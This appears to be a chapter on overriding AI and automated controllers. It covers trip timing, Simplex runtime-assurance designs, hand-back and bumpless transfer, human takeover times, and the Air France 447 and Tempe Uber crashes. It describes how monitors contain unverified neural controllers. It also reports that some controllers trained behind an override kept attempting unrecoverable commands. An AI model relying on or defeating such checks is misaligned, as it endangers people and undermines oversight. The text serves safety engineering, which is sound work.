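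The NRC made a similar assumption in *Item B-17*, its study of whether to require more automation. The study's 1982 estimate assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and automatic controls once in 10,000. These figures were inputs to a cost calculation with very large uncertainties. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without a new requirement, after training, simulators and emergency procedures had improved.

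Regulators also count the 30 minutes from different moments. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from the moment the operator learns that protection is needed. If the instruments take 5 minutes to reveal the problem, an action needed 32 minutes into the accident satisfies the association's rule but not ONR's.

Under ONR's method, a crew that is ready to act after 12 minutes gets no credit for acting before minute 30. If the action takes 5 minutes, the safety analysis must show that the plant can stay safe without it until minute 35. A crew that needs 40 minutes to diagnose the problem gets credit only from minute 40. In a real accident, the operators may act sooner by starting a safety system early or restoring one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing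 demand.

ONR allows exceptions for simple situations. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already controlling the load, faces few possible faults and can respond to all of them by stopping. Most of the half hour is for working out what has happened, and the crane driver has little to work out. A driver whose car alerts them to take over on a motorway has only seconds and may have been looking elsewhere.

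### Choosing between automatic and manual override

A person can serve as the override only if the slowest credible human response, plus a margin for mistakes, is shorter than the least time the hazard might leave. Otherwise the override has to be automatic. When only seconds are available, as with the vessel or the humanoid robot whose warnings came about half a second before it hit the ground, only an automatic override is fast enough. With several minutes, a practised response to a clear alarm may be acceptable in a process plant, but a nuclear regulator would expect automation or a strong justification for not using it. With hours, a person's ability to investigate before acting may matter more than speed.

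If even the automatic response is too slow, the design has to change. Lowering the trip point would allow 2 more seconds for each bar, but would make spurious trips more likely. A faster valve would shorten the response. Slowing the process can help most, but the vessel's pressure would have to rise about fifty times more slowly for a control-room operator to meet Bridges's limits.

Even where an automatic trip is fast enough, a manual control can be worth having for hazards that no sensor measures. If the manual control works differently from the trip, it may also still work when a fault disables the trip.

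Replacing the ordinary controller with an AI can shorten the time available even if the protection stays the same. The 12 seconds depend on a pressure rise of 0.5 bar per second. If that figure came from the old controller's typical failures, an AI that opened several valves at once might raise the pressure by 1.5 bar per second. The vessel would then reach its limit in 4 seconds, before the 4.8-second trip finished. The calculation should therefore use the fastest rise that the pumps and valves physically allow. An AI agent that acts through software may have no such physical limit, and can complete many commands before a person has read the first alert.

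## Switching to a backup controller

When shutting down isn't safe, as with an aircraft in flight, a backup controller has to take over. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s so that they could upgrade the software of a running control system without endangering the physical system it controls. Researchers now also use it to contain controllers that they can't verify, such as neural networks. A monitor called the decision module switches from the unverified controller, known as the advanced controller, to the verified backup.

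### The recoverable region

The switch to a backup controller has to happen while the system is still in the recoverable region. A backup that can only brake, for example, can't help a car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define the recoverable region, R, as a set of states that contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. A backup that takes over inside R can therefore keep the system safe indefinitely.

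Let s be the current state, a the advanced controller's proposed command, and f(s, a) the state one control step later. The decision module must switch to the backup whenever

f(s, a) is outside R.

It checks this before the command takes effect. A command that fails the check never reaches the actuators, so the system is still inside R when the backup takes over.

A simpler design would predict the system's path for a fixed time and switch only if the prediction included an accident. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this popular approach doesn't guarantee safety, because inertia and delays can make an accident unavoidable before the backup takes over. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a one-second prediction would detect a collision only when the obstacle was 20 m away, but would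 need more than 33 m to stop if it braked at 6 m/s².

### A car approaching an obstacle

The recoverable region for that car follows from its stopping distance. At speed v and deceleration b, the distance is

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

Suppose that switching to the backup and applying the brakes takes 0.5 seconds, which would be part of the response-time budget. The car travels another 10 m in that time, so the switch must come at least 43.3 m before the obstacle. If the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, the car may cross that line just after a check and travel 2 m before the next one. The decision module should therefore switch when the distance to the obstacle is no more than

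33.3 + 10 + 2 = 45.3 m.

The threshold rises with speed, from 14.3 m at 10 m/s to 157.3 m at 40 m/s, so no single distance would work as a trip point. The region consists of combinations of speed and distance.

These figures are for a car that holds a steady speed until the brakes act. If the AI's last command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², and it stays in force for the full 0.6 seconds, the car covers 12.4 m and reaches 21.2 m/s. It then needs 37.5 m to stop, which raises the threshold from 45.3 to 49.8 m. A designer who can't predict the AI's commands has to allow for the greatest acceleration the engine can produce.

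### Where to draw the boundary

One formula is enough to calculate the recoverable region for a car braking in a straight line, but engineers usually have to use software that estimates every state the backup might lead to. To be safe, the software overestimates that range, and the errors accumulate, so it may fail to prove that some recoverable states are recoverable. The decision module switches to the backup in those states too, which is safe but unnecessary.

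Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce these unnecessary switches while the system is running. After each switch, their software examines the state that the advanced controller's rejected command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup could have kept the system safe from there, it adds that state to the region, and the decision module will allow a command that leads there next time. If not, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back into the region. The guarantee still holds because the region grows only when there is a new proof.

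The strength of the actuators also limits the region. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses a backup that balances an upright pendulum by pushing harder the further it leans. Beyond a certain angle, the backup would need more force than the motor can supply. The paper sets the switching threshold 1.9° short of that angle, so the backup starts with some force in reserve.

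The mathematical guarantee covers a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simplified two-dimensional drone. It fails for a full drone model with 12 state variables at the control interval used. A learned controller flew that drone in simulation, but in the main result the backup never had to intervene. This result is good evidence for the learned controller, but it doesn't show that the backup could have saved the drone.

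Like a trip, a recoverable region protects only against hazards that someone has specified. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or driving through a restricted area. A Simplex system that guarded only against collisions and similar driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%. It also cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31% to 15%.

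### Handing control back and retraining

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup keeps control after a switch. This is reasonable if the AI has a serious fault, but wasteful if a capable AI has made one bad decision. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, retrains the AI while the backup is in control and returns control to the AI when the danger has passed.

While the backup is in control, the AI continues to compute commands, but they have no effect on the system. A simulator calculates what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalizes any that would have left the recoverable region. In a test with a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles, the backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. In runs from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining, the number in which the AI attempted an unrecoverable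 command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Retraining didn't weaken the safety guarantee, which never depended on the AI's behaviour.

How an AI learns from overrides greatly affects whether it keeps attempting unrecoverable commands. In a separate experiment with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command during training with the backup's command, and trained the AI on the replacement. These controllers attempted an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were instead penalized for their own unrecoverable commands attempted none. An AI that trains behind an override may therefore come to rely on it, unless the training process also records what the AI tried to do.

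### When nobody can verify the backup

Some of the best backup controllers are themselves neural networks or programs that solve a difficult optimization problem at every step, and proving them safe in advance may be impossible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof because it checks each of the backup's plans before using it.

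At every control step, the AI proposes one command and the backup adds the commands that should follow it. For a car, the combined plan might be to accelerate for one step, then brake to a stop and stay there. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the AI's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module rejects it and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

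The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan, the remainder of a safe plan is still safe, and the decision module replaces a plan only with another safe one. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. In one simulation, neural networks steering 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle caused a collision when they acted alone. With the Black-Box design, every aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet from the others.

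A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but it would never let the AI act, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second property, which they call transparency. The AI stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real backups and decision modules will sometimes miss or reject safe plans, and the system will then override the AI unnecessarily but remain safe. Safety now depends on the decision module and its simulation, rather than the backup, being right every time.

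### How long the advanced controller can continue

Three related methods start with a backup controller that can bring the system to a known safe place, such as a lay-by, and keep it there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same simulated tasks.

Backup control barrier functions adjust the advanced controller's command without fully replacing it. At each moment, the software predicts the path the system would take under the backup and finds the smallest safety margin along it, h. It then chooses the command closest to the advanced controller's that satisfies conditions based on

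(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. The backup's path serves only to calculate the limits, and the backup itself never takes control.

Model predictive shielding simulates the advanced controller for one more update interval, followed by the backup. If the simulated path is safe and ends in the safe place, the advanced controller keeps control for that interval. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

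The method called gatekeeper tries many possible switching times instead of one. It finds

T* is the longest time T, from 0 up to a search limit, for which running the advanced controller for T and then switching to the backup is safe.

The advanced controller keeps control if T* is greater than zero. The search includes the single interval that model predictive shielding tests, so gatekeeper permits the advanced controller in every state where shielding does, and sometimes in others.

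Those other states matter when a system has to pass through a place where the backup wouldn't work. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with a safe pocket in one wall, averaging their results over five trials. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In the middle of the corridor, the robot could neither outrun the obstacle nor get back to the pocket in time. It could still reach the goal if it left just after the obstacle passed.

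| Method | Time steps with the main controller's command unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| gatekeeper, testing times in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. In a motorway test with a clear lane ahead, gatekeeper left the main controller's commands unchanged 100% of the time, compared with 67.5% for shielding and 60.8% for the barrier function.

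These tests used conventional main controllers, whose future commands are easy to simulate. To work as well with an AI that steers from camera images, gatekeeper would have to simulate what the camera will show several seconds ahead. A shorter search limit makes this easier, but it also makes gatekeeper behave more like model predictive shielding.

### Why the slowest check matters

The computing times in the table are averages, so they don't show whether a method is always fast enough. The decision module has to finish its check in every control period, including the one in which the AI makes its worst mistake.

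Suppose a check takes 0.01 milliseconds, except one time in 10,000, when it takes 100 milliseconds. The average is only 0.02 milliseconds, but at 20 checks a second, a slow one occurs about every eight minutes, and a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m before it finishes. Slow checks may also coincide with danger, because a crowded scene can take longer to analyse.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured both figures on a wheeled robot designed for parcel delivery. Its decision module could choose between two backups. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and generally returned the robot to its path sooner. The advanced controller could continue as long as either backup could recover. To leave the robot little to compute, the researchers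 calculated the recoverable regions beforehand, which took about 100 minutes for each version of a backup they considered.

The 81,749 checks took 0.0281 milliseconds on average. The longest took 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times the average but less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period. However, the checks cover only about 68 minutes of operation, and a rarer delay might appear in a longer run. Jäger and colleagues say the worst case needs further analysis. The Black-Box design handles late checks more safely by treating them as failed, but this works only if a separate timer enforces the deadline.

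A switching rule can account for a known delay. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, simulates one car following another, with the same 20 m/s top speed and 6 m/s² braking as the example above. Each driving plan has a certificate that guarantees its safety for a limited time. If a new plan takes 20 milliseconds to prepare and only 19 remain, it will arrive too late. Malik's scheduler therefore requests a new plan when the time remaining falls to the worst-case preparation delay plus two checking intervals, and switches to the fallback if only one interval remains. With a delay of 50 milliseconds and checks every 5, it requests a new plan at 60 milliseconds and switches to the fallback at 5.

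Malik compared this time-based rule with two triggers that used only the distance between the cars. Both triggers allowed safety violations in every setting tested, with delays from 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the time-based rule allowed none.

### Rapid switching back and forth

A system that can hand control back may do so too eagerly. Phan's rover shows how this could happen. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s², and the backup has to stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, with another 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the limit for recovery is

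0.8² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m.

Once the backup starts braking, the rover needs less distance to stop, so it may be back inside the recoverable region after a single step. If the AI then regained control, it could accelerate towards the same obstacle and trigger the backup again. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out actuators and can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

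One fix is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. Phan and colleagues return control to the AI only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This includes an extra margin of 0.4 m, the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed. They found that the exact size of the margin made little difference. It doesn't affect safety either, because the original switching condition still applies after the AI regains control.

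Distance isn't always a good basis for the return threshold. For a simulated artificial pancreas, the only safe fallback was to stop delivering insulin, since the device can't remove a dose it has already given. There, Phan and colleagues returned control to the AI only if a simulation predicted that the AI wouldn't trigger the backup again within a set time.

Another fix is a minimum dwell time, during which a newly selected controller must stay in control. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) uses a dwell time of two control steps in a system with several backups for an aircraft's pitch, which is 40 milliseconds for a backup that acts every 20 milliseconds. A dwell time should delay only the return to the advanced controller or a change between backups that are both safe. If it also applied after the advanced controller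 regained control, it could block an urgent switch to the backup.

To avoid repeated switching between its two backups, Jäger's robot can change backups only once in each recovery, and only to the one with the shorter guaranteed recovery time. The researchers also tried different amounts of hysteresis before returning control to the advanced controller, and found no systematic effect in simulation. The two thresholds were already far apart, since the recoverable region extended well beyond the region in which the robot returned control.

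### Bumpless transfer

Even a single switch can cause a jolt if the backup's first command differs greatly from the advanced controller's last one. Bumpless transfer prevents this by starting the backup from the current output.

The problem is common with proportional-integral controllers, which add two terms. The proportional term is the current error multiplied by a fixed gain. The integral term builds up from past errors and supplies the steady output that the system needs. Suppose that an AI is running a tank's heater at 60% of full power, the temperature is 5% below its set point, and the backup has a gain of 2. The backup's proportional term is

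2 × 5% = 10%.

For the backup to keep the heater at 60%, its integral term must start at 50%. If it starts at zero, the heater drops to 10% at the switch, and the tank cools further while the integral term builds up. Letting the backup's integral term accumulate while the AI is in control can be just as bad, because the term responds to errors that the backup cannot correct and may reach an extreme value.

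Engineers solve this by having the inactive backup continually reset its integral term to

actual output − gain × error.

The backup then matches the current output whenever the switch comes, and adjusts it gradually from there.

In an emergency, however, the current output may be the problem. If the AI is running the heater at full power when the tank is already 5% too hot, the formula sets the integral term at 110%, and the backup's first command is also full power, even though a jolt would be much safer. Designers can limit the integral term's starting value, or use bumpless transfer only when the AI's last command was acceptable. For the car approaching an obstacle, the backup should brake hard immediately.

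Blending the two controllers' commands also smooths the change. The backup's share rises from 0 to 100% as the system approaches the edge of the safe region. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers' commands can cancel each other out. If the AI steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it. They chose a complete switch partly because it is harder to prove that every blend is safe than to prove that the backup is safe.

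### What the proofs assume

A Simplex proof shows that the system stays safe if certain assumptions hold. The 45.3 m threshold, for instance, is based on a car that can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the decision module would still switch at 45.3 m, but the car would hit the obstacle at up to 11.5 m/s.

The researchers deliberately introduced steering faults in Jäger's robot and required it to stay within 1 m of its path. When the simulation used the same simplified equations as the proof, predicting one 50-millisecond step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 1,000 runs of each configuration. The real robot behaved differently from those equations, so it needed a much longer prediction.

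| Prediction time | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

A longer prediction makes the decision module switch earlier, which leaves room for errors in the model. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the system also protected a neural network trained to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, the system intervened once per run on average, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. But the researchers found a suitable prediction time by testing, so the original proof doesn't guarantee that the same time will be long enough elsewhere. They propose including effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay in the model itself.

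Mehmood and colleagues don't consider it overly burdensome to require an accurate model, since conventional control theory requires one too. However, an ordinary controller can often correct a small modelling error through feedback. If the error delays the switch to the backup for too long, the backup may be unable to recover.

The decision module also needs an accurate measurement of the system's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the state completely. If the car's speed sensor reads 18 m/s when the true speed is 20, the calculated threshold falls from 45.3 to 37.8 m, and the car can hit the obstacle at 9.5 m/s. Engineers can raise the threshold to allow for the largest plausible sensor error, but only if they have established how large that error is. A sensor fault shared by the AI and its backup can cause both to fail.

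Finally, the delay must have an upper limit. Malik's proof assumes a known maximum time for preparing a new plan and an instantaneous switch to the fallback. If the car's switching delay is 1 second instead of the assumed 0.5, it travels an extra 10 m before braking and can hit the obstacle at 11 m/s, even if the model, sensors and backup all work correctly.

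## Handing control to a human

A backup controller can track the system's state while inactive, so that it is ready to take over correctly. A person who has been watching an automated system, or reading a phone beside it, must first work out what is happening. Engineers can calculate a braking car's recoverable region, the conditions from which it can still stop safely, from its speed and brakes. When the fallback is a person, the region also depends on what they have noticed, what they remember and what they have practised.

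### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself towards roadworks that its software can't handle. A chime and a vibrating seat give the driver an *alert*. The driver looks up from a phone and turns their *attention* to the road. They see that the lane is closed and a lorry is alongside, which gives them an *understanding* of the situation. They take *physical control* by putting their hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake. They have *stable control* only after some steering corrections, once the car is travelling steadily behind the lorry.

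People don't always go through these stages in order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding anything.

Researchers usually measure takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The driver can intervene by steering, braking or pressing a button. Takeover time doesn't measure whether the intervention was right or how long the car took to settle.

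Drivers can take much longer to regain steady control of a car than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator and found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering.

Drivers can also have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel without being ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, but 21 of 76 still hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers hadn't understood that they needed to act.

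### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, and the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the handover from autopilot to pilots almost second by second.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near the top of a cloud layer. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots, with the less experienced one flying. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

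The flight-control computers also switched out of their normal mode, which stops a pilot from raising the wing's angle to the oncoming air so far that the wing stalls, or loses lift. The new mode, one of several known as alternate law, had no such protection, and sideways movements of the stick acted more directly on the aircraft. The pilots therefore took over an aircraft that handled differently from usual, close to the highest altitude it could sustain.

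| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 42 s | Guidance bars reappear, directing a climb |
| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 min 37 s | Captain returns |
| 1 min 40 s | Stall warning stops |
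| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea |

In the first two seconds the aircraft rolled 8.4° to the right. The pilot flying countered with large sideways movements of the stick, which kept the aircraft rocking, and pulled back at the same time. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11°. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

The pilot probably first pulled back on the stick because he was startled and because false pressure readings made the altimeter show a loss of about 300 feet. BEA couldn't establish why he went on pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. When the other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

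When the computers rejected the speed measurements, the screen listed the consequences one after another but did not report the rejection itself. The second pilot spent valuable time reading the list out. Both pilots mentioned the loss of speed information, but neither called for the procedure for it.

That procedure would have had them switch off the flight directors, which draw a pair of bars on the main display to show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, but the flight directors were still on, so the bars returned whenever the computers had enough valid data. The autopilot, unlike the bars, would have stayed off until somebody pressed a button. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude, but when they reappeared four seconds before the long stall warning, they guided the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet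 per minute. BEA thinks it likely that the pilot followed them, and that their return made them more believable.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although he needed to lower it to recover. An altitude alert had already been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds, and two brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. Nothing on the display confirmed the new warning. He may also have mistaken the shaking of a stalling wing for a sign of flying too fast.

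The warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid, and the warning could not sound without them. Lowering the nose restored the readings and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling back, which silenced it. When the captain came in, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the intermittent warning made it harder for him to work out why.

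The crew had physical control of the aircraft throughout but didn't understand the situation. The pilot announced that he had the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and the control surfaces responded to his inputs until the end. BEA concluded that the safety case for a loss of airspeed assumed pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and choose the procedure. But a crew that can't steady the aircraft has no attention left for diagnosis, so the same moment of confusion prevents both steps. This problem extends well beyond this flight, and Boeing's later assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would respond have attracted similar criticism.

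BEA looked at earlier losses of airspeed in cruise and found that those crews didn't apply the emergency manoeuvre either, and that nearly all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This crew's mistakes therefore shouldn't all be put down to unusually poor piloting. The earlier flights landed safely even though their crews missed the procedure. The sustained climb made this case different.

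### How automation weakens its human backup

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem with handing control to a human. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but still rely on people for whatever they don't know how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes this remaining job harder. Manual skills fade without use. Operators who control a process continuously know its present state and where it is heading, but one who steps in suddenly has to work this out from scratch. People are also bad at watching for rare failures, since even a motivated person can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation tends to hand over control when conditions are abnormal, so the operator needs more skill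 than usual despite having had less practice. The most reliable automation may therefore require the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

There is good experimental evidence that people lose track of a situation when automation handles it for them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had left more of the decision to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. This happened within a single experiment, too soon for their skills to have faded.

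The evidence on fading skills is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. A drill that tests only whether operators can work the valves could therefore miss a more serious loss of these thinking skills.

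Air France 447 fits Bainbridge's argument imperfectly. Nobody had trained the co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so this wasn't a skill they had lost. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Thousands of hours in the cockpit hadn't taught them the skill either, because the autopilot flies the plane during cruise.

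### How long drivers take

Drivers are the human fallback that researchers have studied most. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

To find out what makes drivers slower, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

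| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

A few studies also found that drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task, and that drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when the alert included sound than when it was purely visual. Another meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, uses 42 papers to examine what drivers do besides driving, and separates the visual, auditory, manual and mental demands of those tasks.

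Drivers who were given more time to take over were slower to do so. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7, probably because they used the extra time to look around before acting. The slowest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore be acting with more care than one who reacts quickly in a panic.

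For the same reason, 2.72 seconds isn't a safe figure to design for. It is an average of averages that mixes urgent cases with non-urgent ones. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers.

Even if the average response time stays the same, a wider spread can mean that many more drivers take over too late. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for response times because it has a long tail of slow ones. In 10,000 handovers, about 210 drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 27 would need more than 10. If the standard deviation were 3 seconds, about 310 would need more than 10, over ten times as many. Zhang and colleagues found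 that the spread of times within a group rises strongly with its average, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow ones.

The worst takeovers on real roads may be worse than the studies suggest. Nearly all of the 129 studies took place in simulators, and only 5 used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that researchers are watching and can guess that something will happen, so they have more reason to be ready than a driver on the fortieth uneventful commute of the year.

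### What the UN driving rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, is designed for the possibility that the driver won't respond. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request that the regulation calls a transition demand. The car keeps driving while it waits. The warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

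In the basic form of the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car covers 361 m during the 10-second wait. It then needs another 163 m and 9 seconds to stop.

The regulation also deals with drivers who touch the wheel without being ready. During a takeover request, holding the wheel isn't enough to switch the system off. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. But the drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track would have passed this attention check.

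A minimal risk manoeuvre doesn't always reach a safe state, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it. A newer set of draft UN rules uses more modest wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) shows that "minimal risk manoeuvre" was replaced with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

The newer rules, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026, cover systems that do all of the driving, including those in cars with no driver controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the car must record safety-relevant data. By the forum's own account, included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on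 the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* notes that the rules don't apply to assisted driving, so they exclude the systems that depend most on a watching human.

There are two parallel instruments because countries belong to different treaties. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) dates to 24 June 2026. The other is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, which isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation will fail. Otherwise, it takes effect on adoption at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected, which was about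 a month after the vote.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's fallback was an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how little warning an automated system could give its human operator. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was crossing the road. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds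 before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

The software then did nothing about the hazard for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

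When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, a collision was unavoidable. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

The lost second mattered even though the car couldn't have stopped in time within the system's braking limit. The speeds in the NTSB data put the car about 22 m from the pedestrian when the software recognized the emergency. Braking immediately at the limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. That is a best case, since braking force takes time to build up and Uber had limited how abruptly the system could apply the brakes.

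The alert came too late for a human to use. The fastest average response time for any group in the takeover studies was 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long as the operator had. The arrangement could work only if the operator was already watching the road and spotted the pedestrian unaided, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

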